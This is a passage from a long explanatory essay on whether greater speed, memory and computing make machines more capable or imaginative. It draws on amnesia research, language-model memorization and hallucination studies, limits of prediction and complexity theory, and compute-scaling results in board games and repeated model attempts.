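*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) provides evidence against the idea that losing memories frees the imagination. Hassabis and his colleagues asked five people with amnesia, who had damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, and ten healthy people to imagine ten situations, such as being on a beach, in a museum or at a possible Christmas event. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1.

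The patients mainly struggled to put a scene together. They described separate images that didn't form a single place. They averaged 0.1 on a measure of how well the scene held together, compared with 3.7 for the healthy group. The researchers gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells so that he didn't have to draw these details from memory, but his scenes didn't improve.

Earlier cases also suggested a link between remembering the past and imagining the future. *The history of episodic memory* describes a patient of the psychologist Endel Tulving who could not remember anything that had happened to him or imagine anything that might happen to him. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* recounts that Henry Molaison, the most famous amnesic patient, known for decades as H.M., was once asked what he would do the next day and answered "whatever is beneficial".

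But one of the five patients in the 2007 study imagined scenes normally, despite severe amnesia. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, looked for a similar patient and found Jon, who had had amnesia since childhood and could also construct imaginary scenes. Each man had lost about half the volume of his hippocampus, but what remained was still active. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports another case and notes that researchers have disputed the 2007 finding.

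Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, found that other kinds of imagining can also survive damage to the hippocampus. They asked patients with such damage how events might have turned out differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people at taking an episode apart, adding new elements and changing the order of events.

These cases suggest that picturing a scene requires brain machinery that normally also serves memory. A person can have that machinery and still be unable to recall yesterday, so good recall isn't strictly necessary for imagination. But memory and imagination failed together in most of the patients, and none of the cases suggests that a failing memory improves imagination.

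### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

The Japanese primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa proposed that humans gave up exact memory during their evolution in exchange for language. Sana Inoue and Matsuzawa had tested a young chimpanzee named Ayumu at Kyoto University. Five numerals appeared at random positions on a touch screen, and white squares covered them after about a fifth of a second. The participant then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. In results they published in 2007, Ayumu succeeded in about 80 percent of trials and university students in about 40 percent.

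But Ayumu had practiced far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people had reached Ayumu's level after a lot of practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson came to a similar conclusion in 2010. People therefore don't seem to have lost the ability, and the evidence for a trade-off is much weaker than the first result suggested.

If memory and language compete for space in a skull, a species may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. A data center has room for both, so this trade-off, like Kelly's, doesn't apply to it.

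### How much a language model remembers

The third step, that computers recall exactly, is true of files on a disk but not of the neural networks that now do most of what people call AI. Training uses text to adjust a language model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. The finished model contains the adjusted numbers but no copy of the text.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much of the training data survives this process. They first trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so a model could do well only by memorizing them. They then calculated how much using the model shortened a description of the data, and counted that reduction as memorized information. As they added data, the total rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

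Their example of a modern system is a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, which is roughly 1/2,000 of the size of the text, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Even if the text were compressed to a tenth of its size without loss, it would be nearly 200 times too large to fit.

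The exact limit depends on the model and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter with a different setup. It also found, as others had, that a model's capacity grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Storing each parameter more precisely helps much less. When Morris and colleagues doubled the computer memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, or about 9 percent.

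The researchers then repeated the experiment with ordinary text, which has patterns to generalize from. As long as the text fitted within the models' capacity, they mostly memorized individual passages. Once there was too much of it, they memorized less of each passage and became better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation the paper offers is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common.

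This is the best evidence from machines for the imperfect-memory argument, because limited memory seems to make the model generalize. But a model with more memory need not generalize worse. Developers can fill the larger memory by training the model on more text. The model then stores more in total and still has to find patterns, which is roughly how language models have improved. More memory would be a handicap only if new text ran out, and even then developers can discourage memorizing, for example by stopping training early.

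Morris and colleagues also tested whether the models could complete training passages from the first 32 tokens. Models trained on a very small dataset completed every passage correctly. Those trained on a very large one completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so their successes came from general knowledge of the language. The researchers had removed duplicates from the training data, but a real model can often recite a famous poem because it has seen the poem many times in training. People memorize poems in much the same way.

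### Fabricated answers

A model that rebuilds text from general patterns can also produce something plausible but false, such as a court case that never took place. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues explained these errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and his colleagues calculated that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should be wrong about at least a fifth of the birthdays after its initial training. Later training often makes the problem worse, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that gives that answer.

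Language models' errors resemble human false memories. In both cases, a system that generates likely details sometimes generates wrong ones. Language models also meet Dyson's condition, since they usually choose each word partly at random and make mistakes. Braga and Logan's description of computers as machines that go from one logical step to the next does not fit what these programs produce, even though the chips still follow exact rules.

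However, making things up isn't evidence of much imagination, since a wrong birthday is no more inventive than the right one. The errors show that the model generates its answers instead of looking them up, but they don't show that the answers are original. Kalai and colleagues also argue that fabrication is avoidable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. If they are right, developers can reduce the errors without taking away the model's ability to generate.

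### An exact archive and a machine that forgets

A machine can also have both imperfect and exact memory. Many AI systems now combine a language model, which suggests and recombines ideas, with a search engine or database that the system can query for exact wording or correct dates. People have used written records in the same way for as long as they have kept them, and few would say that this harms the imagination.

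Shereshevsky's images came to him whether he wanted them or not, while a database returns nothing until a program searches it. But a search that returns too much can still cause errors. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school math problems and found that the language models of the time got many more of them wrong. A machine with a perfect archive therefore needs to be good at deciding what to ignore, which fits Good's doubts about storage alone.

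In *Why AI must learn to forget*, the philosopher Ali Boyle argues that designers should build machines that forget. Boyle's first reason is that any finite system can store and process only so much. Boyle adds that even if someone could build a machine that never forgot, it would be inefficient and socially dangerous, because forgetting helps memory work properly and makes social life easier.

The social danger is real, since most people would not want a permanent record of every careless remark. The point about efficiency is close to Richards and Frankland's. But Boyle's advice depends on engineers being able to choose how much a machine forgets. If forgetting turns out to help imagination too, they can build in forgetting for that purpose, and a larger memory would let them choose what the machine forgets.

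## The argument from the limits of knowledge

A machine could remember everything it had ever observed and still know very little about the world. Some skeptics build on this, and they make two claims that are easy to confuse:

- No machine can know everything, so extra speed and memory soon stop buying much.
- Imagination exists because knowledge is incomplete, so a perfect knower would have no use for it.

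Mathematicians and physicists have long studied the claim about speed and memory and have proved parts of it, but the claim about imagination is mostly an intuition.

### Laplace's demon

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and that was vast enough to analyze the data. For this intellect, which later writers called Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, points out in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) that the demon was not Laplace's main point. Within two pages, Laplace turned to human ignorance, which is why people need probability.

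Lawrence says Laplace's demon needs three things: laws, data and computation. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains how later physics undermined the idea of such a demon. Some of the data don't exist, because in quantum mechanics a particle has no exact position until someone measures it. Even almost perfect data aren't enough to predict a chaotic system, because tiny differences grow until they dominate. Forecasting the weather fifty years ahead, for example, would take infinitely precise knowledge of the present.

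Laplace's demon could not solve undecidable problems even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. The best-known example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. If a program could do this, someone could use that predictor to write a contrary program. The contrary program would take the description of any program, use the predictor to find out whether that program stops when given its own description, and then do the opposite. Given its own description, the contrary program would stop only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction, so the predictor can't exist.

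In 1990 Cris Moore designed an imaginary pinball machine that works as a computer. The ball's exact starting position holds the data, the bumpers carry out the program, and the ball leaves the box only if the program stops. No general method can tell whether the ball will come out. Similarly, in 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no single method can tell for every material, from a description of its particles, whether it takes a minimum amount of energy to disturb the material from its lowest-energy state.

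All these systems contain something infinite, such as a starting position with endless decimal places. A real object, however, has a finite number of parts, and in principle someone could list every arrangement of them. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore objects to dismissing infinite problems on the grounds that life is finite, and climate scientists have to treat the ocean as a continuous fluid.

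Wolpert has also proved a limit on knowledge that doesn't depend on the particular laws of physics. According to Scientific American, he showed that no device can work out certain quantities in the universe it is part of, so a demon that knew everything about the universe would have to be outside it.

So no machine will be omniscient. But these results apply to people too, and a machine could fall far short of omniscience and still understand much more than people do. The skeptics' claim depends on how quickly the benefits of adding speed and memory shrink.

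### What greater precision buys

Suppose an error in the original measurements for a weather forecast doubles every two days. If forecasters start with measurements ten times as precise, the error takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doublings to reach the same size. The forecast therefore stays useful for about 6.6 more days.

| Measurements more precise by a factor of | Extra days of useful forecast |
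|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.9 |
| 1,000,000,000,000,000 | 99.7 |

A faster computer working from the same measurements does not forecast any further ahead. It helps only when computing speed is the limit, as when a forecast for tomorrow would take a week to calculate.

Errors can grow much faster than this. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Knowing the starting position ten times as precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than two bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems.

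A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that good pinball players keep the ball where they can still act on it and avoid the more chaotic parts of the table, instead of predicting 12 bounces ahead. If a player can hit the ball after every second bounce, errors grow 25-fold between hits, compared with 244-million-fold over 12 bounces. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod hanging from another rod. It swings chaotically when left alone, but vibrating it fast enough makes it stand upright and stay there.

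Control is a good answer for pinball and pendulums, but it requires a way to intervene, and nobody can steer the weather that way. Where a machine can only observe, the table applies to it as much as to a human forecaster.

### Anderson and Lawrence on prediction

Monica Anderson, in a 2010 article, and Lawrence, in a 2016 blog post, argued that limits on prediction also limit intelligence. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, summarizes their argument that, past a certain point, more intelligence is of limited benefit because an unpredictable world forces a mind to spend exponentially more resources on evaluating possibilities. If every event can turn out in ten ways, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten events, and a computer a thousand times as fast can look only three events further ahead.

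Lawrence's version relies more on the accumulation of errors. In a passage quoted in an early draft of Sotala's paper, he wrote that anyone who has tried to forecast a series of measurements knows how soon the future becomes too uncertain to compute: "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates." He compared perfect intelligence to infinite precision in machining, which engineers can approach but never reach.

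Lawrence (2026) has since made a broader argument in *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, comparing promises of superintelligence with the promises of perpetual-motion cars made in 1925. He argues that storage is finite and that computing uses energy, since erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A statistical limit, the Cramér–Rao bound, also restricts how much anyone can learn from a given set of data. In the simplest case, averaging independent measurements of one quantity, an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many measurements, however fast the computer is.

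These limits are real, but the comparison with perpetual motion doesn't work. A perpetual-motion machine would break the laws of physics by running at all, whereas a machine more intelligent than people would break them only if it learned infinitely fast or computed without using energy. The human brain appears to be far from the energy limit, even by Lawrence's own figures. He calculates that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, the bottom of his range for the brain, would need at least about 100 joules a year, while a human brain uses about 600 million.

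His forecasting argument is stronger, because better engineering can't supply missing data. But it limits intelligence only in tasks that require predicting far ahead. Proving a theorem doesn't require such predictions, and a proof doesn't become less reliable as it gets longer if each step is correct.

### Sotala's reply

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but says this doesn't mean people are close to those limits. He draws on research about human experts, who seldom work through every option. They have learned which few details matter in a familiar situation, and they use these to judge what to expect and what to do. Sotala retells the psychologist Gary Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that kind. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, just before the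 floor collapsed into a burning basement.

People can develop skilled judgment only if they get reliable clues and quick feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get both. Intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right, and they perform badly. More computing power doesn't remove this obstacle, since a machine also needs feedback on whether its predictions came true.

Sotala cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting contests as evidence that people could predict better. Volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. Sotala reports their accuracy on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. In the first year, the best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They also predicted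 events 300 days away better than the others predicted events 100 days away.

Most of the better forecasters had no special expertise in the subjects they forecast, and at least some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. Sotala infers that they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others did, so better prediction doesn't always take exponentially more work. This is good evidence against the strongest form of Anderson's and Lawrence's argument, at least for events within a year. For political events three to five years away, Tetlock found that accuracy falls towards chance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attribute this to the unpredictability of the world, not to the forecasters. In their example, the twentieth century would surely have been different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say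 how.

The superforecasters' success is weaker evidence about hardware, because they did better by thinking differently, not by thinking much faster. Sotala suggests two ways hardware could help. A machine could pursue many lines of inquiry at once and combine the results, as teams of forecasters do, but without having to share everything in writing. It could also run larger simulations. Klein estimated that people's mental simulations handle about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models already use tens of thousands of variables.

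Large simulations still need accurate information about how their parts behave. Sotala expects machines to get this through pattern recognition, by learning from data which features matter, including some that people have missed. He adds that someone who copied a brain into software couldn't enlarge its working memory just by installing more memory chips, because the limit may lie in how the brain's networks are organized.

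Sotala concludes only that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence and that rapid growth in its abilities can't be ruled out. The early draft went further, calling it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks. The evidence about forecasters supports the more modest conclusion much better.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

A 2008 objection by Kevin Kelly, who argued that intelligence has many dimensions, is also based on missing data. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he asked readers to imagine that a machine smarter than any person appears in February 2045, and he predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

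Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain the answer. Someone has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Scientists can simulate a cell and speed the simulation up, but they then have to check it against real cells, which still develop at their normal speed. Kelly expects superhuman AI to speed up science, but not overnight.

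*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that better thinkers need less data. People have often had everything they needed for a discovery and failed to make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but the first recorded one flew in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody used them to discover cells until the seventeenth century. The reply also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

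A cleverer experimenter can sometimes get the same answer with far fewer tests. In one puzzle, one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus, and a test on a mixture of samples is positive if the infected one is in it. Testing the samples one by one takes about 500 tests on average. A cleverer experimenter gives each sample a different ten-digit binary number. For each of the ten positions, they mix the samples that have a 1 there and test the mixture. Reading each positive result as a 1 and each negative result as a 0 gives the infected sample's number. All ten tests can run at the same time, so the testing takes only as long as one test.

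Nine yes-or-no tests have only 512 possible combinations of results, so no one, however intelligent, could be sure of using them to find one sample among more than 512. If a test takes a week, no one can have its result sooner. Better reasoning and parallel work can remove most of the waiting in science, but they can't speed up the experiments that remain.

Simulation can replace some experiments. A reader's comment on *Thinkism* points out that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already experiment on detailed computer models of the world, so that for them "the experimentation on the model IS the thinking". But a simulation's accuracy depends on the measurements it is based on. Kelly mocked a scenario in which a new superhuman machine solves protein folding in a few hours. By 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, could accurately predict the shapes of many proteins, which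 now lets biologists skip many experiments. It learned to do this from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

*Think Twice* also mentions the Second World War, during which researchers produced radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within about six years. They had more money, more colleagues and more reason to hurry than in peacetime, and a large population of fast machines might have similar advantages. The example is evidence against the view that experiments fix the pace of progress, but only weak evidence against Kelly, who was attacking the idea of progress in days. His objection doesn't apply to mathematics or to much of computer science.

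### Problems that outgrow computers

Skeptics point to another kind of limit in pure mathematics and computing, where some problems get harder so quickly as they get larger that faster computers hardly help. Pinker gives the example of searching through possible theories.

One of Walsh's arguments against a singularity is that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster, and that no amount of growth makes an undecidable problem decidable. He qualified this by noting that computer scientists usually measure difficulty by the worst case, while much of AI consists of rules of thumb that work well on ordinary cases. But he added that these rules also have limits, so a superhuman machine still couldn't solve some problems well, or even approximately.

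The writer Gwern Branwen answered arguments of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. In Branwen's account, they hold that most tasks requiring intelligence are very hard, so the best mind can solve only slightly larger problems than the others. They conclude that this advantage brings only slightly greater rewards and makes little difference in the long run. The conclusion depends on every step, and Branwen disputes them all.

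The traveling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and the known methods can take impossibly long in the worst case. But people have found the shortest route for one list of 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for a delivery company. A machine can also solve an easier problem instead. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor.

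Small advantages can also have large effects. Branwen compares the chess ratings of Magnus Carlsen at his peak, 2882, and the 2016 program Komodo, 3358. The usual formula gives the program about 94 percent of the points in single games. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. Chess gets rapidly harder as players look further ahead, but this limits both sides, and the program only needs to play better than Carlsen.

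Branwen's answer counters the claim that complexity would keep machines close to the human level, but it doesn't show that more speed always brings proportionate gains. Many ways around hard problems require somebody to think of a better method, a good enough answer or a different question.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Much of what computer scientists believed about hard problems rested on unproved assumptions. One of the most important, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold at once. According to the hypothesis, the work needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*.

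OpenAI released an AI-produced refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the central algorithm on 16 October without human input.

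The notation in Anthropic's title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that can carry out 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion, can handle 50 variables, and a computer a thousand times as fast can handle 60. If a better algorithm needed only 2^√*n* steps, to take an illustrative case, the first computer could handle 2,500 variables and the faster one 3,600. Such a result guarantees that the new method takes fewer steps on large enough problems, but these may be far larger than any that people need to solve.

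Skeptics can no longer cite the hypothesis, or the stronger version that was refuted with it, as a reason to think that certain problems will always take exponential time. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed one of the two, and they lose that support. The refutation is also a reason not to assume that the best known method is the best possible. Branwen had listed the possibility that a widely believed conjecture might turn out to be false among the ways around complexity, but ranked it as the least important in practice.

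The illustration also affects the argument about speed. Faster chips alone would have taken the old methods from 50 variables to 60. The larger gain comes from a new algorithm, as skeptics who stress software would expect, but a machine found it. This is a limited example of the indirect route proponents describe, in which computing power helps find a better program.

Other limits remain. Computer scientists don't know whether P equals NP, meaning whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Even 2^√*n* eventually outgrows every such power. Walsh's point about approximate answers has become stronger. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly beating the standard approximations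 to many problems is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP. Undecidable problems also remain undecidable, because Turing's proof doesn't rest on a conjecture. Weather forecasts are limited by missing measurements, which no algorithm can supply.

### Whether imagination needs ignorance

The argument holds that people use imagination when they lack knowledge. A detective imagines how a murder might have happened because nobody saw it. Scientists invent hypotheses because they don't know the laws, and someone choosing between two jobs pictures both futures because neither has happened yet. Laplace's demon would have no reason to do any of this, because it would already know who the murderer was, what the laws were and which job the person would take.

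Complete knowledge seems to make imagination unnecessary in some small worlds. Chess programs can use tables that list the result of every position with only a few pieces left. A program with such a table can look up the best move in the endgame instead of searching for a promising idea. On this view, a machine that knew enough would do the same in every situation and would no longer have a reason to imagine.

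But people also imagine things when they aren't missing any facts. A novelist knows that the heroine never existed. The amnesic patients who could still describe how events might have turned out differently already knew how those events had turned out. A complete description of the world as it is wouldn't include a symphony that nobody has written, so someone who knew every fact in it would still have to compose the symphony.

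Knowing the facts is also different from knowing everything that follows from them. A beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and the rules determine which moves are best, but finding those moves still takes imagination. Mathematicians also need imagination to find what follows from their axioms. A mind could do without inventive guesses only if it had worked out every consequence, and the limits on computation prevent any finite machine from doing that, even one with perfect data.

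The two claims therefore conflict. If no machine can know everything, every machine keeps some of the ignorance that is supposed to call for imagination, so a skeptic who uses the first claim against superintelligence can't also object that superintelligent machines would know too much to imagine anything. *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* (Vastola, 2020) argues that limits on knowledge and computation force Laplace's demon to become a scientist. A review of Lawrence's own book, *The Atomic Human*, describes its theme as the inevitability of uncertainty, with intelligence emerging as a way to cope with it, and machines face uncertainty too.

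None of this shows that machines can imagine. Imagination may be useful to a mind that lacks knowledge, but lacking knowledge isn't enough to make something able to imagine, since a stone knows nothing and can't imagine.

The research that Sotala describes suggests that knowledge usually gives people more to imagine with, although some people stop looking for new ideas once they think they know a subject. This is evidence against another claim a skeptic could make, that imagination shrinks gradually as knowledge grows, long before knowledge is complete. Bill Flack, one of Tetlock's superforecasters, had to estimate whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack first learned how the tests worked and whether polonium would survive for years in a body. He then thought of several ways it could have got there. Israel or a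 Palestinian enemy might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. In another of Klein's cases, an economics professor foresaw fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, by working out how inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange would affect one another. Less expert people could name only two of these factors and couldn't imagine how events would unfold.

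## Whether more computing can stand in for a better mind

Nobody can speed up a dog's brain, but engineers can run a similar test on a program. They can give the unchanged program far more time or far more attempts and see whether it performs as well as a stronger one. If it does, more computing can make up for a weaker mind, at least on that task.

Developers can use computing at two stages. Training compute goes into building a model. Test-time compute lets the finished model reason longer about a question or try it many times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, raises the question of how to split a fixed amount of compute between the two. Only test-time compute resembles speeding up the dog, because training changes the program.

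### Search and training in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The networks were trained on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Each program used a network to judge positions and searched through possible future moves before each turn, so Jones could strengthen it by training its network more or by letting it search more.

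On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much test-time compute with no change in strength. At that rate, a player with a hundredth of the training needs about 225 times as much test-time compute to play as well. Jones was surprised that one could be exchanged for the other so easily, and suggests that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

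More search can replace training only up to a point. Jones tested searches of 1 to 512 positions. At the measured rate, that range is worth about a 200-fold increase in training, but each player's gains levelled off as its search grew. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that longer training has a similar limit in Connect Four and Pentago, another board game, where a network of a given size eventually stopped improving.

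In principle, a very simple program could play Hex perfectly by following every continuation to the end. The 9×9 board has about 10³⁸ possible positions, so the search would take far longer than the age of the universe even at a billion positions a second. Unlimited speed can replace skill in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, but no real machine is that fast.

The exchange rate also shows that the better players used the same method as the weaker ones, with more computing spent on training. More hardware was enough to produce a better player and not just a faster one, although a skeptic can say that people first had to invent AlphaZero.

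Jones looked for sudden jumps in playing strength, which might have meant that a player had found a key insight, but saw none. A player with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of the games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to its computing, and the highest number won. Jones says this similarity may be a coincidence, and suggests that the smooth progress may be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

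### New chess programs on old computers

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an experiment published by Hippke in 2020, which found that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486, the processor of an ordinary personal computer from 1994. The paper also cites evidence that old programs play much better on modern hardware. In chess, then, faster hardware can make up for some weakness in the software, though better software can also replace a great deal of hardware.

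The same paper has chess results that seem to show a much smaller contribution from software, but they may understate it. Across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, differences in computing power account for 88 percent of the variation in playing strength, which leaves 12 percent for everything else. Hardware and software improved over the same decades, so the 88 percent includes any software gains that coincided with the growth in computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that computing's share implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

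They defend the causal claim by pointing to engineers' tests, such as running a weather model for longer to see whether the forecast improves. Those tests show that computing helps, but not how much of the overall improvement came from it. Hippke's experiment is better evidence on that question because it changes the software and the hardware separately. By the paper's own estimate, a computer a thousand times slower than Deep Blue should play more than 700 rating points worse if its software is no better. In Hippke's experiment, modern software made up for a handicap of that kind.

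In Go, computing accounts for only 49 percent of the variation in programs' performance. Programs improved significantly in 2006, when their developers adopted a search method called Monte Carlo tree search. Two years later, the creators of MoGo, one such program, adapted it to the method and ran it on supercomputers. The new method made it worth buying more hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the later progress came from the method and how much from the hardware.

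### Linear gains and the choice of scale

Thompson and colleagues studied three other fields as well, and in all five they found that steady gains required exponentially more computing.

| Field | Gain that goes with ten times the computing |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points |
| Go | 246 rating points |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 for closeness to the real structure |
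| BP's offshore drilling | Success rate 43 percentage points higher |

The protein result rests on only five programs, and the drilling result on one company. Weather forecasters also gained satellites and better sensors over the same period, so computing probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in forecasts either.

Thorstad's point about linear gains is based on these findings, but it depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point advantage gives the stronger player ten-to-one odds of winning, ignoring draws. Each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so the "linear" gains in chess and Go are exponential gains in the odds of winning.

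| Game | Rating points for ten times the computing | The odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 | 4.0 |
| Go | 246 | 4.1 |
| Hex | 500 | 18 |

In Hex, the odds of winning grow faster than the amount of computing. In chess and Go they grow more slowly, so returns diminish on either scale, but much less than the word "linear" suggests. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* also finds slower growth in Connect Four and Pentago than in Hex, so the rate varies even among board games.

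Thompson and colleagues also fit percentage gains, and find that a tenfold increase in computing raises an Elo chess rating by about 12 percent. But the Elo scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change that percentage without changing the result of any game. Other scales have a ceiling. A company that already strikes oil in 70 percent of its wells can't gain another 43 percentage points.

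This makes linear gains weaker evidence against the claim that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware, but it doesn't establish the claim, since proponents can't just pick a scale on which it holds. Thorstad invited them to supply a plausible measure that grows exponentially and said that nobody had. Since 2025 they have had a candidate, the length of task that an AI system can complete.

### Many attempts at the same problem

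Language models offer a test closer to the sped-up dog, because anyone can run the same model on the same problem thousands of times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average has a 63 percent chance of solving it within 100 tries and a 99 percent chance within 500.

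In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had a fairly weak model try to fix a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The extra attempts more than made up for the model's weakness, since the best single-attempt result at the time was 43 percent, from systems that used stronger models.

However, a problem counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed a set of tests. Without such tests, someone has to pick out the right answer some other way. Taking the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more attempts make it more likely that the wrong answer is chosen.

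Long problems are harder to solve by repetition. Suppose one model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and another 99 percent, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The average number of complete attempts each needs is:

| Steps in the problem | Weaker model (90% per step) | Stronger model (99% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 23,000 |

The weaker model could still catch up at 100 steps if it had enough computers, but at 1,000 steps it could not, even though the two models differ only in how often they make mistakes.

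The weaker model does much better if something can check each step as it goes. It can repeat a failed step until the step passes, so it finishes the 1,000-step problem after about 1,100 single-step tries. This is why more computing helps much more in mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof line by line, than in choosing a research topic. Whether speed can replace quality depends heavily on how easily someone can recognize a correct step, and the dog argument leaves that out.

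### When longer reasoning helps

Developers also train models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This is more like giving a mind extra time than making it start again, since each step can build on earlier ones and the model can correct earlier mistakes.

More reasoning doesn't always help. In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which some models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. In one, models had to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, but the question also included an irrelevant probability. Some models became more likely to use that probability in their answer as they reasoned longer. In another, models had to predict students' grades, and some relied less on sensible clues and more on misleading ones as they reasoned longer.

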